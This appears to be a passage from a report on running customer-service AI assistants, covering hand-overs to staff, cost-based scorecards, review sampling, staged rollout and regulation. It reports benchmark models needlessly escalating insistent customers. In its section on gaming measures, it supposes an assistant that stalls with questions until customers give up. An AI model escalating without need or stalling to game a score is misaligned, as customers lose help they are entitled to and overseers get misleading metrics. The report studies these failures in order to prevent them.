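People who had answered questions were happier and checked less. They were more likely to accept a mistake about a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than about one it hadn't (43%). The recommendations they received also reflected the preferences they had just stated, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of a more personal answer.

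Clarifying questions can still reduce harm if they prevent enough errors. On these figures, customers would accept a third more of the wrong answers, so the error rate has to fall by more than a quarter before fewer customers act on a mistake. The question about a knock or liquid could easily achieve that, but one asked only to seem attentive would not. After the customer replies, the assistant should repeat the other facts it relied on, such as the purchase date and whether the laptop was new.

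### Alibaba's experiment with hand-overs

The best evidence on when to bring in a person comes from the experiment on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace mentioned earlier, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The company randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise a new AI system and 345 to handle every chat themselves. The system ran from 15 to 31 August 2024, after two weeks in which neither group used it. The data cover 680,676 chats.

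Only 5.8% of the chats concerned issues standard enough for the AI. A human supervisor, who was also serving other customers, oversaw each of the AI's chats. Software transferred a chat to the supervisor when the AI couldn't handle the problem (a technical hand-over) or when the customer's messages showed frustration or doubt (an emotional hand-over). Supervisors could also take over on their own initiative.

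Across all chats, average duration fell by about 3%, with no clear change in ratings or in repeat contact within seven days. Among chats the AI was eligible to handle, duration fell by about 15%, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contact for these chats did not clearly change in the main analysis, though it rose by 2.5 percentage points in a check that grouped the data by hour instead of by day. Workers with the AI also switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points.

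The researchers then matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start. The table shows how the AI's chats differed.

| What happened | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hand-over | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional hand-over | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
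| No hand-over | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(The paper gives the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%. Those figures are changes in the logarithm of duration, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.)

Chats that the AI finished alone took about half as long and did not lead to more repeat contact, yet customers rated them much lower. The researchers suspect that the AI's style of communication lowered the ratings. A manager who looked only at ratings might therefore transfer many customers whose problems the AI had solved.

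Timing probably explains part of the difference between the hand-overs. Technical and worker-initiated hand-overs happened earlier in the chat, when customers were only moderately annoyed. Emotional hand-overs came later, and workers put in less effort after them. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with about 10 messages and about 57% after the other kinds. They showed as much empathy but offered fewer concrete solutions. The researchers think workers held back because they saw these chats as hard to rescue.

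The experiment can't show how much an earlier transfer would have helped, because Alibaba randomised which workers had the AI, not when transfers happened. The matching also used the customer's first message, so it could pair a chat that later turned angry with one that never did. Angry chats tend to run long and get poor ratings whoever handles them.

The AI system dates from May 2024, and current models would probably finish more of these chats without help, so the exact hand-over rates are out of date. But the case for transferring customers before they lose patience depends much less on the model.

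### Choosing the moment

An assistant that reacts to every sign of displeasure will hand over too many chats. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 models with simulated customers of different temperaments. When they could escalate, the models handed over 31.2% of chats with a customer who kept pressing after a decision, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Graders marked 152 of those 179 hand-overs as wrong.

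The consultancy Bain argues in *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025) that people find a refusal from a machine less legitimate than the same refusal from a person, which is a reason to be more generous. This is opinion, but it fits warranty claims, where a refusal may cost the customer a lot of money.

The shop could decide whether to transfer a customer based on what the assistant can still offer. If the assistant has no supported answer, or its second attempt has failed, it should transfer the customer immediately, even if they are still polite. If it has correctly refused a claim and the customer objects, it should explain the clause once and offer a review by staff. If a customer then keeps arguing about a late parcel, the assistant doesn't need to transfer them to a manager who would only repeat the delivery date.

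### A bank's triage agent

Some customers need a person before the assistant tries anything. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest for people reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments. It asks questions, classifies the case as one of those types or as inconclusive, and directs the customer to the right team. A second program checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the chat, and can direct them to a specialist phone line.

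Precision is the share of an agent's hand-overs that were needed, and recall is the share of needed hand-overs that it made. The bank reports more than 90% for both. Recall would matter far more than precision for the shop's questions about swollen batteries. If the software recognised 90% of the 50 battery questions a week, the assistant would answer the other five, at an expected cost of $4,000. If 10% of the transfers to the battery team were needless, those needless transfers would waste about $40.

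The bank measured hand-overs with a set of trigger phrases. A frightened customer may use none of them and say only that their son usually deals with the bank. The team tested how well the agent sorted cases on about 3,000 simulated customers, built from phone transcripts and old case records. With GPT-5, accuracy was 30.6% higher than with the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's own experts tried the agent, the gain was 16.0%. The two tests used different cases and possibly different models, but the smaller gain is still a reason not to rely on simulated customers alone.

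Emotional cases are also the hardest to grade automatically. Atreya and colleagues found that a language model's ratings matched those of human experts 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. Since each rating was a yes or a no, 60% may be little better than chance. People should therefore read a sample of the chats with distressed customers, including chats that the agent didn't hand over.

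### What a hand-over should contain

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers about transfers. Customers preferred a "warm" transfer, in which the first agent explains the problem to the second, even when it meant a longer wait. They strongly disliked "cold" transfers, which force the customer to start again.

According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends staff the conversation history and relevant data, Fin can add a summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. None of the vendors' documentation describes a test of whether the person receiving the case understands it. Even if a long transcript is complete, a busy colleague may still have to search it for the important sentence.

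For the laptop, the assistant could send staff a note like this:

> **Request:** free repair of a laptop with a line across the screen.
> **Checked in our records:** refurbished model, two-year warranty.
> **Customer says:** no knocks or liquid.
> **Uncertain:** whether clause 4 covers refurbished screens.
> **Deadline:** the warranty ends on Friday.
> **Promised:** an email by 5 p.m. tomorrow. We asked the customer not to pay for a repair before then.

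The note keeps what the customer said separate from the shop's records because a summary that mixes them can make a guess look like a fact. It also includes the promise, which staff could otherwise unknowingly break. For a sample of cases, the shop could ask the person who took over what the customer wanted and what was still unclear, then compare the answer with the transcript.

### Queues, lost customers and closed offices

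Even a good note is useless if the customer leaves before anyone reads it. Suppose one in ten customers whom the assistant transfers gives up and pays $130 for a repair that the warranty covered. That adds an average of $13 to the $8 cost of each hand-over, which lowers the warranty threshold from 0.95 to about 0.87. The shop should shorten the queue before it accepts more wrong answers, but it can't treat hand-overs as safe while customers are still giving up in the queue.

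The chance of being transferred also puts people off using the assistant. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, had people choose between waiting for a live agent and trying a chatbot that might transfer them. People chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they cared only about saving time, because they disliked transfers and uncertain waits. Showing them average waiting times made them more willing to try it. Telling them what the chatbot could do also helped, but only when the waits were short.

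The researchers recommend giving customers quicker access to staff when the chatbot has failed them. The shop could order the queue by when customers first wrote, rather than when the assistant transferred them. It should also ask for a phone number or email address before the transfer, so that staff can contact anyone who leaves. Those who leave may not come back on their own. In a survey of 3,566 customers by Gartner (2026), only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

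When no staff are available, the assistant should tell the customer so at once and say when someone will be. For an ordinary warranty question, it can record the details and arrange a reply. If the warranty ends that night, it also has to say whether the chat counts as a claim. If the chat doesn't count, the assistant should send the customer the claim form.

In urgent cases, customers need something they can do immediately. If an account has been hijacked, the software could block new orders and address changes until staff take over. A mistaken block delays an order, but a thief may empty an account left unblocked overnight. The assistant should confirm the block only after the system has applied it, and tell the customer to call their bank if the thief could have used a saved card.

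For a swollen battery at 2 a.m., the shop's safety staff should have approved a message in advance, such as this:

> Nobody from our battery team is available until 8 a.m. Don't charge, use, press or pierce the phone. If it is hot, hissing or smoking, move away from it and call the emergency services now. Don't wait for us to reply. If you leave your number, the team will call you when it opens.

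The last sentence is safe to send only if the software really does add the customer to the team's call list.

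## Checking the assistant after launch and changing what is scored

The invented shop now has prices, thresholds and hand-over rules. If its managers still earn bonuses for a high automation rate, they have a reason to loosen all of them. The shop needs a score that improves when the assistant avoids costly mistakes and gets worse when it wastes staff time. It also needs people to read conversations, because a dashboard can't count errors that nobody has noticed.

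### Four measures for the scorecard

The main measure is expected cost per contact. For each query type *t*, multiply the number of wrong answers sent (*W*ₜ) by the error cost (*E*ₜ). Add the hand-over cost (*H*) for each of the *T* conversations that went to staff, then divide by the number of contacts (*N*):

cost per contact = (Σ *W*ₜ × *E*ₜ + *H* × *T*) / *N*

The table applies this to the shop, assuming that staff make no mistakes.

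| Policy | Automation rate | Wrong answers a week | Cost per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 565 | $9.76 |
| One threshold of 0.90 | 88% | 385 | $7.84 |
| Separate thresholds | 85% | 355 | $2.08 |
| Staff take everything | 0% | 0 | $8.00 |

The automation rate ranks the first three policies in exactly the wrong order. Answering everything costs more than having no assistant. An ordinary error count isn't much better. The second and third policies differ by only 30 wrong answers a week, but those 30 are about hijacked accounts and swollen batteries, and they cause the whole difference in cost.

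Tests of real models show a similar effect. Lei and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 each got about 61% of the answerable questions right, but their cost-weighted scores were 0.757, 0.820 and 0.748. Part of the gap came from questions the models should have refused. Gemini refused 90% of these and MiMo refused 82%.

The second measure is the critical-error rate for each query type:

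critical-error rate = critical errors / answers sent, for that type

If every wrong answer about an account or a battery is critical, the assistant that answers everything has a critical error rate of 10% for each of those two types but only 0.3% overall, far below a general limit such as T-Tech's 5%. The assistant shouldn't answer battery questions at all, so the shop should count critical errors on them and investigate each one.

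The third measure covers hand-over decisions. A hand-over was needless if the assistant's draft was right. The assistant missed a needed hand-over if it sent a wrong answer that cost more than a hand-over would have.

needless rate = needless hand-overs / all hand-overs

missed rate = missed hand-overs / all wrong answers and drafts

With separate thresholds, the shop's needless rate is 86% (1,290 of 1,500) and its missed rate is 63% (355 of 565). Both look terrible for a policy that saves almost $77,000 a week compared with answering everything. The shop should therefore price these decisions too:

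avoidable cost = *H* × needless hand-overs + Σ (*E*ₜ − *H*) × missed hand-overs of type *t*

This gives a weekly cost of $16,280 with separate thresholds and $93,080 if the assistant answers everything. Half of the $16,280 comes from 1,020 needless warranty hand-overs, so improving the confidence figure for warranty questions is the most promising change.

The fourth measure is repeat contact, over a period *d*ₜ that suits the query type:

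repeat rate = customers who return about the same issue within *d*ₜ days / contacts, for that type

In T-Tech's A/B test, the measured difference in repeat contact depended heavily on the follow-up period. Stoianov and colleagues report that repeat contact was lower with the new assistant than with the old bot by 3.7 percentage points after 24 hours, 5.2 after 48 hours and 2.9 after five days. Between the second and fifth days, more of the new assistant's customers came back than the old bot's. Some may have discovered errors late, and others may just have had another question.

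The shop could wait seven days before counting a delivery question as settled, 30 days for a return and 90 for a warranty question, by which time most customers would have seen a repair bill. Suppose that of the 180 customers given a wrong warranty answer, 36 come back within seven days and 108 within 90. Using the longer wait then lowers the share of warranty questions that seem settled from 97% to 91%. That is closer to the true 85%, but the shop has to wait three months for the figure.

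In July 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, criticised many firms for relying on indicators that reveal harm only after it has happened, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026). Repeat contact has the same delay, so the shop can use it to check its other measures but needs reviewers to find errors sooner.

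### Choosing conversations to review

Suppose trained staff can read 500 of the week's 10,000 conversations. A random sample of 500 would include about 300 on order status and only two or three on batteries. If the assistant answers everything, it gives five wrong battery answers a week, and the sample misses all five in 77% of weeks. In those weeks, the estimated cost is about $4 per contact too low. In most of the other weeks, the sample catches one error, which is scaled up to 20 and adds $16 per contact to the estimate instead of $4.

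The shop gets a much better estimate if it reviews more of the costly types. A standard rule sets the number of reviews for each type in proportion to

*N*ₜ × *E*ₜ × √(*e*ₜ(1 − *e*ₜ))

where *N*ₜ is the number of contacts and *e*ₜ the expected error rate. For batteries, this calls for more reviews than there are queries, so the shop reads all 50 and divides the other 450 reviews among the remaining types. The table uses rounded numbers and a plausible set of findings.

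| Query type | Random sample | Weighted sample | Errors found | Each error stands for | Estimated weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 300 | 40 | 1 | 150 | $1,500 |
| Return window | 125 | 80 | 6 | 31.25 | $7,500 |
| Warranty cover | 60 | 180 | 27 | 6.67 | $28,800 |
| Hijacked account | 12 or 13 | 150 | 15 | 1.67 | $20,000 |
| Swollen battery | 2 or 3 | 50 | 5 | 1 | $40,000 |
| All types | 500 | 500 | 54 | | $97,800 |

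Reviewers found errors in 10.8% of the weighted sample, almost twice the true rate, because the sample favours types with more errors. To correct this, the shop multiplies the errors found in each type by that type's contacts divided by its reviews. That gives an overall error rate of 5.5% and a cost of $9.78 per contact, close to the true 5.65% and $9.76. A cost estimate from a weighted sample like this is typically off by about 65 cents, compared with about $8 from a random sample.

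The sample has to include conversations that looked resolved. If staff read only complaints and repeat contacts, they would find 36 wrong warranty answers a week and conclude that the assistant gets 3% of warranty answers wrong, when the true figure is 15%. The shop could use its 180 warranty reviews to check all 36 of those chats and a random 144 of the other 1,164. It would find about 18 errors in the random sample. Each sampled chat represents about eight chats, so the shop would estimate that customers haven't reported roughly 145 errors.

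### How T-Tech reviews conversations

Stoianov and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of T-Tech's reviews. Assessors first had to pass an exam on conversations with known grades. The company drew conversations at random from each version of the assistant, whatever their outcome, and mixed them so that assessors didn't know which version they were reading. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category, which they did for about 95% of the items.

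A majority vote is sensible for most of the shop's questions. For questions about batteries, one reviewer's concern should be enough to bring in a safety expert, because the other four may have missed the same detail.

T-Tech kept reviewing consultations after launch. Over 19 days, assessors found errors of some kind in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.1%, compared with 9.3% in the A/B test. Automation averaged between 84% and 88% each week, up from 80.8% in the test. The mix of customers and the samples may have changed, so these figures don't prove that the assistant got worse, but a manager who tracked only automation would have had no reason to investigate.

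### Releasing the assistant in stages

T-Tech introduced its assistant gradually. It tested candidates on 500 past conversations. Then each of four new versions served 10% of customers for nine days, alongside the old bot. The winner then served 45% of customers for eight days before the full launch.

The live trial showed that one result from the past conversations was misleading. On those conversations, a version trained to imitate how staff present their answers won 74% of the decided comparisons with the eventual winner. With real customers, it automated fewer conversations than the winner (78.6% against 84.4%) and made more critical errors (2.8% against 0.9%). Testing on past conversations can therefore reveal that an assistant is bad, but not establish that a promising one will work.

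The shop could use these stages:

1. Replay past conversations. The assistant drafts a reply wherever staff once replied, and reviewers grade the drafts. The test should include every battery and account query on record. It can check only one reply at a time, because the customer's next message responds to what the staff member wrote.
2. Run silently beside staff. The assistant drafts replies to live questions, and the software records which ones it would have sent. Staff answer without seeing the drafts, so the drafts can't influence them.
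3. Open order status to 10% of customers, then to everyone, and then do the same for returns. If a fault doubled the error rate on order status for a week, it would cost only $180 at the 10% stage.
4. Open warranty questions, but send only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Account and battery questions stay with staff.

The shop should assign each customer, not each conversation, to the assistant or to staff. Otherwise a customer who returns after a wrong answer could count against the wrong group.

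The shop also has to decide in advance what result will stop the rollout, because managers who have already announced a launch will be tempted to explain away bad results. Suppose the shop lets the assistant answer warranty questions for a third of customers, and it sends about 200 answers in the first week. The shop expects 2% of them to be wrong, and above 5% it would be cheaper to hand the questions to a person. It could review all 200 answers and stop the rollout at the tenth error. If the true error rate is 2%, the chance of stopping is less than 1%. If the true rate is 10%, the shop will almost certainly stop. At exactly 5%, the chance is about even, but this matters little because answering and handing over then cost the same.

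A single reply that says a phone with a swollen battery is safe to charge should stop the rollout. Someone on duty needs the authority to switch the assistant off, and enough staff must be available to take over its conversations.

### When to revise a threshold

The threshold, 1 − *H*/*E*, depends only on the prices *H* and *E*. If the assistant becomes less accurate, its confidence figures should fall and fewer answers should clear the threshold. Raising the threshold as well would count the problem twice, so the shop needs to know whether the accuracy or the prices have changed.

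| Event | What changes | What the shop does first |
|---|---|---|
| New warranty terms | Accuracy, and which past answers still count as right | Sends affected questions to staff and labels new drafts |
| New model | The meaning of the confidence figure | Repeats the replay and silent run, then recalibrates |
| Staff shortage | The hand-over cost | Lowers thresholds in the code until a set time |
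| New kind of query | The shop has no error cost or accuracy figure | Sends it to staff until it has both |

A vendor may change the model without the shop noticing. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for firms to learn of significant model changes from their suppliers. The shop should require this notice in its contract. It could also run the same few hundred questions every night to catch unannounced changes, which would show up as sudden shifts in answers or confidence.

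New kinds of query are easy to miss because the software may assign them to an existing type. If the shop starts selling electric scooters, the software could label a question about a wet scooter battery as an ordinary warranty question. It needs a "none of these" label, and reviewers should read a sample of the queries that get it. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

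### How people can game the new measures

Cost per contact is harder to game than the automation rate, but a manager under pressure can still lower it, most simply by relabeling costly queries. If the assistant answers everything and someone classes the 50 battery queries as returns, each of the five errors is counted as costing $40 instead of $8,000. The reported cost falls from $9.76 to $5.78 per contact, but customers get the same dangerous advice. To prevent this, reviewers should decide the query type from the conversation, without seeing the software's label.

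Understating an error cost is more subtle because it also changes what the assistant does. Suppose a manager lowers the cost of a wrong warranty answer from $160 to $50. The threshold falls to 0.84, so the assistant, which is usually right on 85% of warranty questions, starts answering all 1,200 of them. The reported cost drops from $2.08 to $2.02 per contact, but with wrong answers still counted at $160, it rises to $4.00. The shop can reveal this by reporting results at both the old and new error costs whenever one changes.

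If the score leaves out hand-over costs, the easiest way to improve it is to hand over everything difficult. Also handing over all return questions would reduce wrong answers from 355 to 180 a week but raise the true cost from $2.08 to $3.38 per contact. T-Tech guarded against a similar problem by also measuring how often its assistant met the customer's need.

An assistant could also keep asking questions until the customer leaves. That conversation has no wrong answer or hand-over, so the formula gives it a cost of zero. The shop should count abandoned conversations and assign them a cost, perhaps after calling a sample of those customers to find out what happened. The same calls would show whether repeat contact had fallen because customers were happy or because the shop had hidden its contact page.

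### Who should own the prices

Nobody whose bonus or fee depends on the score should approve the error costs. That rules out the team that runs the assistant and any vendor that charges per resolution. Both can supply evidence, and the support manager is the best source for the cost of a hand-over.

The finance team can estimate refunds and legal claims, the complaints team can estimate what customers lose, and safety staff should advise on batteries. A named senior manager outside the support department should then approve the figures and take responsibility for them. In a small company, that person is probably the owner.

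Each penalty in the scoring should have a short record of the evidence behind it, who approved it and when it is due for review. In its July 2026 review, the FCA found that firms often had little evidence for their monitoring thresholds and that boards often read reports without challenging them. The better firms gave each problem an owner and tracked it until it was fixed.

### What regulators expect

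Regulators are especially concerned about customers who need a person and can't reach one. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) protects customers of banks and lenders. In 2023, its *Chatbots in consumer finance* warned that chatbots that block access to human support can lead to legal violations. It also said that a chatbot may not recognise when a customer is invoking a legal right, which someone disputing a card payment might be doing.

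The agency's approach has since changed. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to ‘crack down’ on bank chatbots* (2024) reported plans for rules or guidance on time-wasting chatbots. But the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) describes a deregulatory programme in which the agency withdrew nearly 70 guidance documents. Banks still have to follow the consumer laws behind that guidance, because withdrawing it doesn't repeal them.

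In the UK, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice. It creates no new rules, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that firms remain responsible for what happens to customers who use their AI tools. The good examples include clear triggers for escalation and monitoring of live results. In one, a firm keeps an up-to-date list of signs that a customer is vulnerable, and its chatbot uses the list to flag people who may need a human adviser. The FCA also warns that human review can become a formality.

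Regulation Tomorrow reports that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, has received very few complaints about AI but wants the FCA to clarify what it expects on customers' access to a person. According to the Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026), courts have yet to decide how often a company should test and audit its chatbot.

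The European Union has gone further with its rules on financial contracts sold at a distance, which have applied since 19 June 2026. Arthur Cox's *Distance marketing reforms* explains that customers dealing with a chatbot must be able to get human help before they sign. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* adds that they keep this right after signing where justified.

A proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend customers' access to a human agent well beyond finance. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, it would cover online shops and require companies to let existing customers speak to staff if they can't find a solution. The European Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026, and the European Parliament and member states still have to consider it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy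 Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cases.

A customer's right to speak to a person doesn't depend on how confident the assistant is. The shop should transfer customers who ask, even when the draft is almost certainly right, and not count those transfers as needless hand-overs. It should also plan for them, because a better assistant may not make customers ask less often. In T-Tech's A/B test, customers asked for a person in 11.8% of conversations with the old bot and 11.7% with the new assistant. If 11.7% of the 8,500 customers whose questions the shop's assistant answers asked for a person, staff would have almost 1,000 more conversations a week.
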